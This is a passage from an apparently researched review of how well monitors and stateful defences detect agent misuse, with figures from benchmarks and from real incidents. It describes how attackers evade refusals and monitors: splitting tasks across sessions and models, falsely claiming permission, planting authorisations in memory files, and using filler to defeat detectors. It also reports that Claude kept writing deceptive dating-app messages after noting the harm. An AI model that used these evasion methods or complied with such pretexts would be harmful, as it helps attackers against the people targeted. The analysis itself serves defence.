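The content monitor had the highest AUC of the four on decomposition attacks but was close to chance on prompt injection. Most of this difference comes from the benchmark's design. Every injection trace contains a malicious instruction, even those counted as harmless, where the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that checks a session for malicious content should give both kinds a high score. The content monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces the maximum score, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%.

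An AUC of 0.521 therefore means that the monitor was barely better than chance at detecting whether the agent had obeyed the injected instructions. It may still have detected the instructions themselves. Its flags might satisfy a developer who wants to find malicious emails, but not one who wants to stop agents from acting on them.

The same problem affected the DecomposedHarm prompts, which Pramod and colleagues adapted to include the user's messages and the tools' outputs but not the agent's replies. These prompts had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.585 on prompt injection. Changing one of them to include the agent's messages and rate its latest action raised the AUC from 0.511 to 0.852 on Gemma 4, and from 0.617 to 0.987 on Qwen3.6, another open model.

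Guard models scored in between. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on ordinary decomposition traces and 0.803 on prompt injection. Its harm categories don't include an agent following instructions its user never gave. Replacing those categories with the benchmark's own policy list raised the AUC on decomposition traces to 0.928 but didn't improve it on prompt injection.

Rating actions with the full history is the better choice for an agent that faces both decomposition and prompt injection attacks. It lowered AUC by 0.008 on decomposition but raised it by 0.464 on prompt injection.

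### Flags that come too early

The content monitor caught 95.6% of harmful decomposition traces, but its first flag fell inside the harm window in only 16.6%. Even for the quote monitor, that figure was just under half. Nearly all of the mistimed flags came before the window, and at most about 3% came after it.

The content monitor did poorly partly because of how the benchmark gives credit. This monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful action. Stopping the session there would be ideal, but the flag gets no credit because the window opens with the agent's reply. When the team counted only scores on the agent's messages, the share inside the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%.

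Many of the other early flags were also reasonable. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or searching for someone's login details. Preparation doesn't count as harmful under the labelling rules, but a human reviewer might well want to know about it. Two were for steps that were already harmful, and one had no basis.

The timing figures are too optimistic in another respect, because the team chose the thresholds after seeing the results. They also tried setting each threshold in advance, using a tenth of the harmless traces, and averaged the results over 500 random choices of that tenth:

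| Monitor | First flag in window, best threshold in hindsight | First flag in window, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Content | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Action | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Quote | 49.5% | 35.9% |

The message monitor had better timing than the action monitor when thresholds were set in advance. If a monitor reads the whole session, its suspicion score can rise sooner, and a threshold low enough to catch most attacks lets it flag a session on weak evidence. A higher threshold delays the first flag but also makes the monitor miss more attacks.

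How much the timing of a flag matters depends on what the system does next. If it asks the user to explain the task before continuing, an early flag does little harm. If it ends the session or closes the account, the developer needs evidence that the user would have gone on to do harm. Late flags are worse when the harm is irreversible, such as when data has already left the company.

Most safety tests don't measure timing. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that much of the field still judges single turns, and proposes reporting how long a detector takes to respond at a given threshold. The Oxford window adds a penalty for responding too soon.

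### Checking a plan before it starts

Some agents write a plan before they act, so a detector can read all the steps before the agent takes any of them. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model turn each of 14 ordinary-sounding business requests into a plan with three subtasks. All 42 subtasks passed two safety filters, but ten of the plans broke company policy. One would have published customer records to an outside service without the required approval.

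A second language model that read each plan as a whole flagged all ten confirmed attacks and none of eight harmless plans. Its detection of all ten means little, because Ahad and colleagues counted a plan as a confirmed attack only if this same model had flagged it. A separate set of fixed rules, which traced where data would go, provides better evidence. The rules flagged nine of the ten confirmed attacks and none of the harmless plans, though eight harmless plans are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

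Ahad and colleagues also claim to prove that no improvement to a filter on single subtasks could close the gap, but their own results cast doubt on this. They had a small language model score each subtask separately against company policy. In 12 of the 14 scenarios, at least one subtask scored 4 out of 5, high enough to count as a violation when the model scored whole plans. The filters may have missed these subtasks because they are designed to detect toxic or dangerous content, not breaches of a company's data rules. The small model was not accurate enough to replace them, since it also wrongly flagged 36% of plans that followed the policy.

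### A generous allowance for false alarms

A false-positive rate of 10% would be far too high for most products. If one session in a thousand were harmful, more than 99% of the action monitor's flags would be false alarms.

Pramod and colleagues chose a false positive rate of 10% because most of their monitors could meet it. At 2%, the message, content and action monitors on Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and attack. In those five, the monitors gave the maximum score to more than 2% of harmless sessions, so even the highest threshold flagged too many.

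Coarse scores add to the problem. The team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on a quarter of the traces and took one whole-number score for each message. For the action monitor on decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless sessions, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of attacks. Asking for finer scores might give developers better thresholds between 9 and 10.

These results also qualify the claim that decomposition attacks are surprisingly easy to guard against. Several of the DecomposedHarm prompts reached AUCs of around 0.95 on Gemma 4. But the versions with worked examples gave the maximum score to 10% to 31% of harmless sessions, so they couldn't meet even the 10% limit. Pramod and colleagues adapted the prompts to longer agent sessions, and the original monitor may do better on the shorter lists of requests it was designed for.

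A developer could still use such a monitor to select sessions for a slower and more accurate check, as Anthropic does with its probe.

### Refused requests

A monitor may also flag sessions in which the agent has already stopped the attack. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful traces up to a chosen point and added a refusal by the agent. In one version, the agent refuses just before its first concretely harmful action.

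At the 10% threshold, the message monitor on Gemma 4 flagged 28% of these sessions, the quote monitor 38%, the action monitor 47% and the content monitor 95%. The message and action monitors flagged only steps before the refusal. The content monitor scored the refusals above 9 out of 10 on average. When refusing, the agent usually names the harm it suspects, and the monitor apparently treated this as further evidence of malicious intent.

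Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives, because there was no harmful action left to prevent. This rule makes sense for a monitor that decides whether to interrupt an agent. But the user still made a series of requests that led towards harm, and may try again, so a developer who records each user's behaviour might want to store the flag without sending it to a reviewer.

### What rereading costs

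A monitor that rereads the whole session after each message processes the early messages many times. In a session of 30 messages of 100 tokens each, it processes 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 46,500 tokens, while a monitor that reads each message once processes 3,000. With twice as many messages, the first figure nearly quadruples and the second doubles.

Developers can reduce this computation in several ways. The action monitor skips many checks by running only after the agent's messages. A monitor can also store its intermediate results for text it has already read, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. *DeepContext* (2026) goes further with a detector that keeps a running memory of the conversation and updates it after each turn. This avoids rereading, but the memory may lose a detail that becomes important only later.

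Having the monitor reason at length was not worth the money. Pramod and colleagues tested four prompts with and without instructions to reason step by step. With reasoning, Gemma 4 wrote 49 to 80 times as much text, and its AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much, and its AUC fell by 0.004 to 0.024. Asking the monitor to rate actions instead of content made a much larger difference on prompt injection, at little extra cost.

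### Synthetic sessions and fixed attacks

The sessions behind the Oxford results came from one model that had been given the attacker's goal, so the agent in them may have described its actions in more revealing terms than a real agent would. Pramod and colleagues tested for this by having Gemma 4 rewrite 50 harmful traces without being told the goal. The content monitor's AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. They didn't repeat the test with the message monitor, which receives only the agent's latest message and might depend more on its wording.

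They also ran a small test with an attacker that adapted to the monitor. For each type of attack, they took 40 traces that the monitor had caught and had Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's explanations. In the injection traces, Gemma 4 could also reword the hidden instruction. The attacker received the monitor's reasons for flagging each trace and had five attempts. At the 10% threshold, the attacker evaded the action monitor in one of the 40 decomposition traces and none of the injection traces.

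This is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker couldn't change what the agent did or what the user asked for. A real attacker could split the task differently, drop the step that triggered the flag or wait to see how the agent responded. Pramod and colleagues point to SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of attacks built to evade monitors of agents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in all ten trials. The attacker in that benchmark is the agent, which chooses its own actions, so the result doesn't directly predict how often a malicious user would succeed.

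## Harm spread over separate sessions, accounts and models

A monitor that reads a whole session can still miss an attack that continues in another one. If the attacker starts a new session under the same account, the provider has every request and could read them together. If the attacker uses several accounts, the provider still has every request but may not know that they belong together. If the attacker also uses other companies' models, no single provider has every request, and no provider sees the requests sent to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

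### Combining a capable model with a permissive one

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) first described misuse that combines individually safe models. In its threat model, an attacker has access to a set of models and wants a harmful output, such as a working malicious program. At each step, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt, using all the outputs so far. The attacker succeeds if a model produces the harmful output within a fixed number of steps.

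Glukhov and colleagues had already argued that somebody could assemble something harmful from pieces that a single filtered model would permit. An attacker with a second model can also use pieces that the first would refuse. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful, so the attacker can give the difficult part to a strong, guarded model and the easy part to a weak model that seldom refuses.

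In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to obtain programs with a deliberate security flaw, using 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote an ordinary program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and a weaker model then altered it. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and had the flaw. The table gives the success rates:

| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
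|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone scored 0% because it refused nearly every request that mentioned the flaw. Splitting the task helped little or not at all when the same weak model did both parts, so the gain came from the code Opus wrote. Opus never produced anything harmful, so even a perfect detector on its traffic would have flagged nothing.

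Misuse uplift is how much more of a harmful task an attacker completes with a guarded strong model than with an unguarded weak one. Adding Opus gained 39 percentage points over Llama 2 70B's better result alone, but only 6 over Mixtral's. The often-quoted 43% therefore comes from the pairing with the largest gain. In a second experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, Opus solved only related harmless problems, yet Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5%.

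An AI model wrote the tasks in both experiments and another judged the results. Jones and colleagues also didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a direct attack might have worked better on some tasks. The models are now old, and it isn't clear whether progress since then has increased or reduced the uplift. Success rates tended to rise with the quality of both models, but a weak model that improves enough can do the whole task without help. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of transfer "capability laundering" and finds that recent models which refuse a harmful task can still help a weaker, unaligned model complete it.

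### Splitting an agent's work

An agent that can edit files and databases can both write and carry out the parts of a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents work in a test environment with databases, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

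Kothamasu and colleagues gave each agent every harmful task both whole, as one request, and split into subtasks, which it received in order. In the split version, they cleared the conversation after each subtask, as if every subtask came from a new account. The agent could build on earlier steps only through the changes those steps had left in the environment. A task counted as completed if the result met every condition on a checklist. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks.

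| Model | Whole: refused | Whole: completed | Split: refused | Split: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |

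The first three rows are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each. Six of the seven models refused at least 88% of whole tasks but at most 17% of split ones, even though a split task gave each model about six chances to refuse.

Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller, older Haiku 4.5, but refusals account for only about a third of that difference. They account for just over half of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5-mini. The rest came from failures to carry out the work, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Nobody designed these failures as a safeguard, and they may disappear in a later model. Opus 5 also met 61.9% of all the checklist conditions, which means that many of the failed attacks still got partway.

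Splitting seems to have made the work easier as well as less suspicious. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fairly few tasks, whole or split. Among the rest, it completed about 21% of the whole tasks and 33% of the split ones.

This makes it hard to use DecompBench to measure misuse uplift. As a control, the team ran a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of the whole tasks but completed none, so they are too hard for a weak model to do in one go. But the team didn't test this model on the subtasks, which are easier. The benchmark is good evidence that splitting a task gets around refusals, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs a guarded model to do the parts.

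The team also designed the tasks to be easy to split, which many harmful tasks may not be. On MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark that divides up existing tasks, splitting lowered GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its completion rate from 32.6% to 48.5%. Both changes are much smaller than on DecompBench. Nearly half of the DecompBench tasks concern audit tampering or financial crime, so the averages are less informative about the other six categories. On the other hand, GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might split the tasks better.

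### What a filter on each subtask would catch

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave all 1,522 subtasks, one at a time, to three guard models. Llama Guard 4 judged 97.3% of them harmless, compared with 97.0% for Granite Guardian 4.1 and 96.5% for Qwen3Guard. One person checked 150 subtasks and agreed with each guard model on 95% to 99% of them, so the guard models were mostly right about individual subtasks.

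A filter that flags only 3% of subtasks has several chances to catch a split task. If its flags are independent, all parts of a six-part task pass with probability 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so the filter flags at least one part in about 17% of such tasks.

The true figure depends on how the flags are spread across tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks with six parts each, and a filter flags 3% of the 600 parts, or 18 parts. If no two flags fall in the same task, the filter catches 18 tasks. If the flags are as concentrated as possible, it catches only three. The estimate that assumes independence is close to the upper limit, so it can't be much too low but could be far too high.

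There are good reasons to expect some bunching of flags within tasks, since the parts of one task share a subject, a set of names and an author. If the guard model is especially sensitive to the subject, or GPT-4o had difficulty disguising it, several parts may trigger flags. If each task has just one step likely to be flagged, flags will seldom coincide and the figure will approach 18%. Kothamasu and colleagues report the overall share of flagged subtasks but not how many tasks contained them, so their results don't show how much bunching occurred.

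If the filter flagged harmless projects as often as it caught attacks, one task in six, a flag would also be no evidence of an attack. A bookkeeper or database administrator may send six requests much like the ones in the benchmark. If the guard models flag 3% of such requests too, they will interrupt about one harmless six-part project in six. DecompBench has no harmless projects for comparison. With a stateless filter, an attacker can also reword the blocked part and send it from another account.

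The parts of a DecompBench task do come together in the environment the agents change. A monitor there could in principle connect a file from one session with an action in the next, if it had a record of where the file came from. According to *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents*, agent systems often don't track the origin of such files (a "provenance gap"), and innocent-looking material from an early session can contribute to harm much later. Defences such as *AGATE* (2026) try to keep that record.

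### Espionage through Claude Code

Real attackers have also split their work across sessions. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The group's software divided each operation into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking stolen passwords, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate in isolation. The software tracked the overall attack and combined results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

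The attack didn't rely on decomposition alone, since the same report describes role-play as "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and the tasks looked legitimate partly because of this false claim of permission. Splitting the work probably helped by keeping the target list and the final purpose from most of the Claude instances. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the same tasks without the cover story, or to the cover story without the splitting.

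Anthropic detected the group because the attack was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. A patient attacker who made a few dozen requests would leave much less of a pattern. Anthropic notes that it could observe only the use of Claude, so its account can't rule out that the group used other companies' models for part of the work.

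### What attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which draws on prompt logs that AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on attackers' machines. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, presents task splitting as the main finding. Talos itself puts more weight on the finding that, most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work and the model complied.

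Claiming to own the target was among the most common methods. Other users described their work as a security contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Some wrote a general authorisation into the agent's memory files so that it applied to every later session. The same list includes splitting risky work over several sessions and files as an effective method.

Several of the cases involved little or no splitting. One user asked for a tool that floods a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model built the basic tool and objected strongly only later, when the user appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In another case, a model described a bulk email campaign as close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the user claimed that the recipients were existing customers, even though the user's own files contradicted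 this. A monitor that read each whole conversation would have had much of the evidence it needed.

The clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without supervision. It divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent had the whole objective. Talos found that its operators had succeeded against several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of refusals. The operators also seem to have favoured neutral wording in the agents' instructions, so splitting may not fully explain these results.

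Talos gives no counts, so the share of attacks that relied on splitting can't be calculated from its account, but its descriptions suggest that simply claiming to have permission was more common. Hephaestus and the espionage campaign both had purpose-built software to divide the work, which takes more effort than typing a false claim. Checking whether users really have permission would probably stop more of the attacks Talos describes than linking users' sessions would, but it would not stop a split attack whose parts need no permission.

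### Several providers and borrowed accounts

Some later cases are closer to the combinations that Jones and colleagues described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Claude wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the human workers, and an image model made profile pictures.

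The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange. The evidence of it was in the apps' advertising and payment systems. However, the instructions told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, and in a few exchanges Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued. A stricter detector might have been able to use these signs.

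Another case involved a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The developers designed the platform to send a competitor's more permissive model any requests that Claude would refuse. If this works, Anthropic's classifiers receive only the requests that the developers expect to pass, so fewer flags could mean that the evasion is succeeding. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. Its investigation began when the biology classifier blocked a grant application, so a detector that receives only part of the activity can still give human investigators a place to start.

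The same report shows that an account does not reliably correspond to one person. One hacktivist rotated through stolen access keys, which mixed the attack with the traffic of the keys' owners. In another case, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. If a monitor had kept a separate history for each account, no single history would have contained most of the hacktivist's activity, and the reseller's customers would have looked like one very busy person.

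The largest example of harm spread over accounts is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. One campaign, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A single answer is of little use for training, so almost all the harm comes from the answers combined. But the campaign added the same instruction to each request, which makes the requests easier to link than six different coding tasks.

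When an attack uses several providers, the target organisation may have a fuller record of it than any provider does. Every step that touches its network can leave a trace there, whichever model produced it. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's Biasini advises companies to log what AI agents do on their networks and not to trust the models' own safeguards. The target's logs don't cover steps that happen elsewhere, such as writing the malicious program.

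### What the logs leave out

The Talos logs come from people who left them where researchers could find them, which careful attackers are less likely to do. The logs are also incomplete. For one operation that stole passwords and access keys, Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files but no conversations. For another, which used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, it had conversations but none that connected the AI to the mining tools. In the security-testing cases, Talos often couldn't tell whether the user was a criminal or somebody testing with a client's consent.

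Providers' records have a different bias, because they cover only the misuse that providers caught. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its automated safeguards and investigators had identified all of them. If every part of a split attack looks harmless and the accounts have no visible connection, nothing prompts an investigation and the attack never enters the data. A small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, though it also gives no reason to think they are common.

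Attackers often split a task and falsely claim permission for it at the same time, so the effects of the two can't be separated using either kind of record. An experiment could separate them by giving agents the same harmful tasks whole and split, each with and without the claim. DecompBench compares whole tasks with split ones but doesn't vary the claim separately.

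## Tracking users and traffic over time

To catch an attack spread over many sessions, a provider has to keep some record of past requests. The provider can track requests by account, or it can track them by subject, comparing each new request with those from all other users. An attacker can evade tracking by account by switching accounts. Tracking by subject still works in that case, but it may group unrelated users who ask about the same thing.

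### Questions that measure misuse uplift

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of questions for testing account-level records, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). The questions had to be ones that guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, didn't qualify because two versions of Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of it without refusing.

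The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept a new question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the biology candidates passed, leaving 50 questions. A smaller set has 15 questions on cybersecurity. The team relied on agreement between models instead of expert checking, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

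Brown and colleagues write misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the attacker's success rate with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the unguarded weak model's success rate alone. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which also split the questions and combined the answers. Each attack could query the guarded model up to 12 times per question. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly:

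| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

Decomposition made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best, raising the score from 1.3% to 45.3%. The uplift is about 20 percentage points, because an attacker who gets nothing from GPT-5 can still guess, and Qwen alone scored about 25%, no better than guessing. When Qwen answered its own sub-questions, it scored 28% to 33%, so GPT-5's answers may have added only 12 to 18 points. With 50 questions, any of these percentages could easily be ten points too high or too low.

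GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so many weren't innocuous enough to avoid refusal. The uplift also disappeared when the attacker had a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. Uplift was smaller on cybersecurity than on biology, partly because the guarded models refused fewer cybersecurity questions.

### From suspicious prompts to suspicious users

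Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognise the attack prompts. They counted sub-questions derived from BSD as harmful and those derived from WMDP as harmless. This is a hard test because even the harmless prompts concern hazardous subjects. Separating the attacks from ordinary traffic would probably be easier.

Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposition prompts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89, though a real defender seldom has examples of the exact attack in advance.

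To judge users instead of prompts, the team gave each simulated user a history of 10 to 400 prompts. The trained Llama Guard scores every prompt, and the system keeps the 30 with the highest scores in a buffer, a small store of past prompts. A language model then reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful. If it decides that the user is, the system refuses all later requests. The AUC on decomposition attacks improved as follows:

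| Model that makes the decision | Single prompts | User's buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model benefited much more, probably because it is better at comparing many prompts. But Brown and colleagues built each history by sampling prompts, so the improvement may come from noticing that a user had sent several suspicious ones rather than from working out a plan behind them.

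### Why the latest prompts are the wrong ones to keep

A simpler design keeps each user's latest 30 prompts. An attacker can defeat it by sending harmless filler until the harmful prompts drop out, in much the same way that attackers on image classifiers can clear a limited query history. If a user sends 400 prompts, four of them harmful and evenly spaced, the latest 30 will contain a harmful prompt less than a third of the time. A buffer that instead keeps the most suspicious prompts can retain a harmful one no matter how long ago the user sent it.

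Filler still weakens the buffer, because the scores that decide what it keeps are unreliable. With an AUC of 0.76, an average of about 95 of the 396 harmless prompts in this example would outscore a given harmful one, and the buffer holds only 30 prompts. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the buffer will contain an average of 1.3 of the four harmful prompts and nearly 29 harmless ones. This assumes the filler is about sensitive subjects, since small talk would score too low to enter the buffer.

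The published results show a similar weakness. At a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, only 13% to 19% of the buffer system's flags were correct. Brown and colleagues report false-positive rates of 81% to 87%, but each figure is exactly 100% minus the share of correct flags, so it measures the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users who were flagged. The buffer system did perform well as filler increased. When one prompt in 1,000 was harmful, 13.9% of its flags were correct, compared with 0.3% for a detector that judged prompts separately.

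### Recording capabilities instead of suspicion

A score reflects how suspicious a prompt looked when it was sent, but a harmless-looking piece may become important only when the user obtains the rest. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) therefore propose keeping an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, the system permanently marks the components that the model's answers and actions supplied. It flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen share of the components of any one attack.

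If an attack has six components and the threshold is half, the third component triggers a flag, even if the user obtained the first one months earlier. Adding harmless sessions doesn't help the attacker because they don't change the marks. Isak and Dressman report that a competing design, which compresses earlier sessions into a summary, became less accurate when they added harmless sessions or repeated parts of the attack.

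In a test of nine models on two harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one message, 26% with the parts spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each part in its own session. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half of the components. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were no more vulnerable to the split version.

The permanent inventory disadvantages long-standing customers, who collect more marks the longer they use the service. A web developer may legitimately build a login page one month and an email tool the next, and both could be components of a phishing kit. The system also can't recognise an attack whose components nobody has listed, and Spera's lists of forbidden capabilities have the same limitation. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker stays on one account.

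### Linking requests without knowing who sent them

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request. Its system has to find the parts of an attack among millions of unrelated requests using only the text.

TwinGate uses two encoders, which are small language models that turn a text into a list of numbers called a vector. The frozen encoder, which the team left unchanged, gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Similar meaning isn't enough to link the parts of an attack, because one part may be a question about wiring and another a question about insurance. So the team trained the second encoder to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful aim.

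Training compares requests in batches. For a harmful request i, it minimises

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ) ]

where P(i) is the set of other requests in the batch with the same harmful aim, and the outer sum runs over each p in that set. The inner sum runs over every other request j in the batch. The product zᵢ · zⱼ measures the similarity of two vectors and is at most 1, and τ controls how strongly the training responds to differences in similarity.

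Suppose τ is 0.2 and the batch contains one other part of the same attack and one harmless request. If the similarity is 0.8 for the attack part and 0.2 for the harmless request, the fraction in brackets is about 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is about 3. Training therefore moves the parts of an attack closer together and pushes harmless requests away from them.

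Harmless requests appear only in the inner sum, so training doesn't pull them towards each other. Sun and colleagues call this asymmetric contrastive learning. A version that also clustered the harmless requests did much worse. The training data also includes each complete harmful request, which gives its dissimilar parts a common point to move towards. They left the complete requests out of the tests, since a real attacker wouldn't send them.

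When a request arrives, TwinGate computes both vectors and compares them with those of all stored requests:

1. If the frozen encoder finds a near-copy of an earlier request, the system repeats the earlier verdict.
2. Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds any earlier request with a sufficiently similar aim, the system blocks the new one.
3. If neither applies, the request goes through.

In each case, the system then stores the vectors and the verdict. The check for near-copies protects harmless users, since many people ask the same questions and the trained encoder might otherwise treat the repetition as an attack.

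The earlier request in step 2 doesn't need to have been blocked. The first part of an attack normally passes because nothing similar is in storage, but its stored vector then helps to detect the next part. In a test with one attack per harmful aim, the first block came at the 2.65th request on average, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one cut recall from 0.77 to 0.73, and requiring three cut it to 0.51.

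### TwinGate's results

The full dataset has 3.62 million requests. It includes about 604,000 stand-alone harmless requests, plus 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful tasks that were split into parts. The same models split both kinds of task, which prevents the encoder from simply learning to recognise a splitting style. The team set aside a tenth of the tasks for testing.

TwinGate had a recall above 0.76 and wrongly flagged less than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that reads a window of recent requests had a similar recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, because its window mixes many people's traffic.

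Both TwinGate figures may be too favourable. An attack counts as caught if the system blocks any of its parts, even if the attacker could do without that part or rephrase the request. The team also removed harmless requests that Llama Guard flagged. This keeps mislabelled attacks out of the harmless data, but it probably also removes many legitimate questions from toxicologists and security researchers, whom such a system is most likely to block by mistake.

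Sun and colleagues also ran live attacks with a program that adjusts its questions as it goes. It succeeded about 99% of the time with no defence and 9% against TwinGate. Rewording every part raised the success rate against TwinGate to 16%. The rate reached 18% when the attacker had a copy of the trained encoder and searched for text that would move each request away from blocked ones. Making more attempts didn't help, because each failed attempt added another vector for later requests to match.

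### What to do with 2,000 false flags

If ten of a million requests are harmful, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.002 produces about 2,000 false flags. Even if it catches all ten harmful requests, only one flag in 201 is correct.

Human reviewers couldn't check every flag. Reviewing 2,010 flags at five minutes each would take about 168 hours, but TwinGate can process a million requests in ten minutes. At that speed, it would produce nearly 300,000 false flags a day.

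Blocking every flagged request removes the need for review, but it also blocks some legitimate requests. Somebody who sends ten requests a week would rarely be wrongly blocked. If the errors are independent, an agent that sends 500 requests during a task has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, and a single block could stop the task.

A second, more accurate detector would reduce the number of false flags. If it catches nine of the ten harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the 2,000 harmless ones, reviewers get 29 cases, nine of them real. But if the two detectors' errors overlap and the second wrongly flags 10% of the harmless requests, reviewers get 209 cases, and only 4% are real.

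The system could also respond less severely. Russinovich and colleagues suggest giving a less detailed answer or asking the user for more context. These responses do less harm when a flag is false, though an attacker who is asked for context may have a convincing explanation ready. Delaying the answer gives a slower detector time to work but does little to deter an attacker who is willing to wait.

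### Escalating groups of sessions

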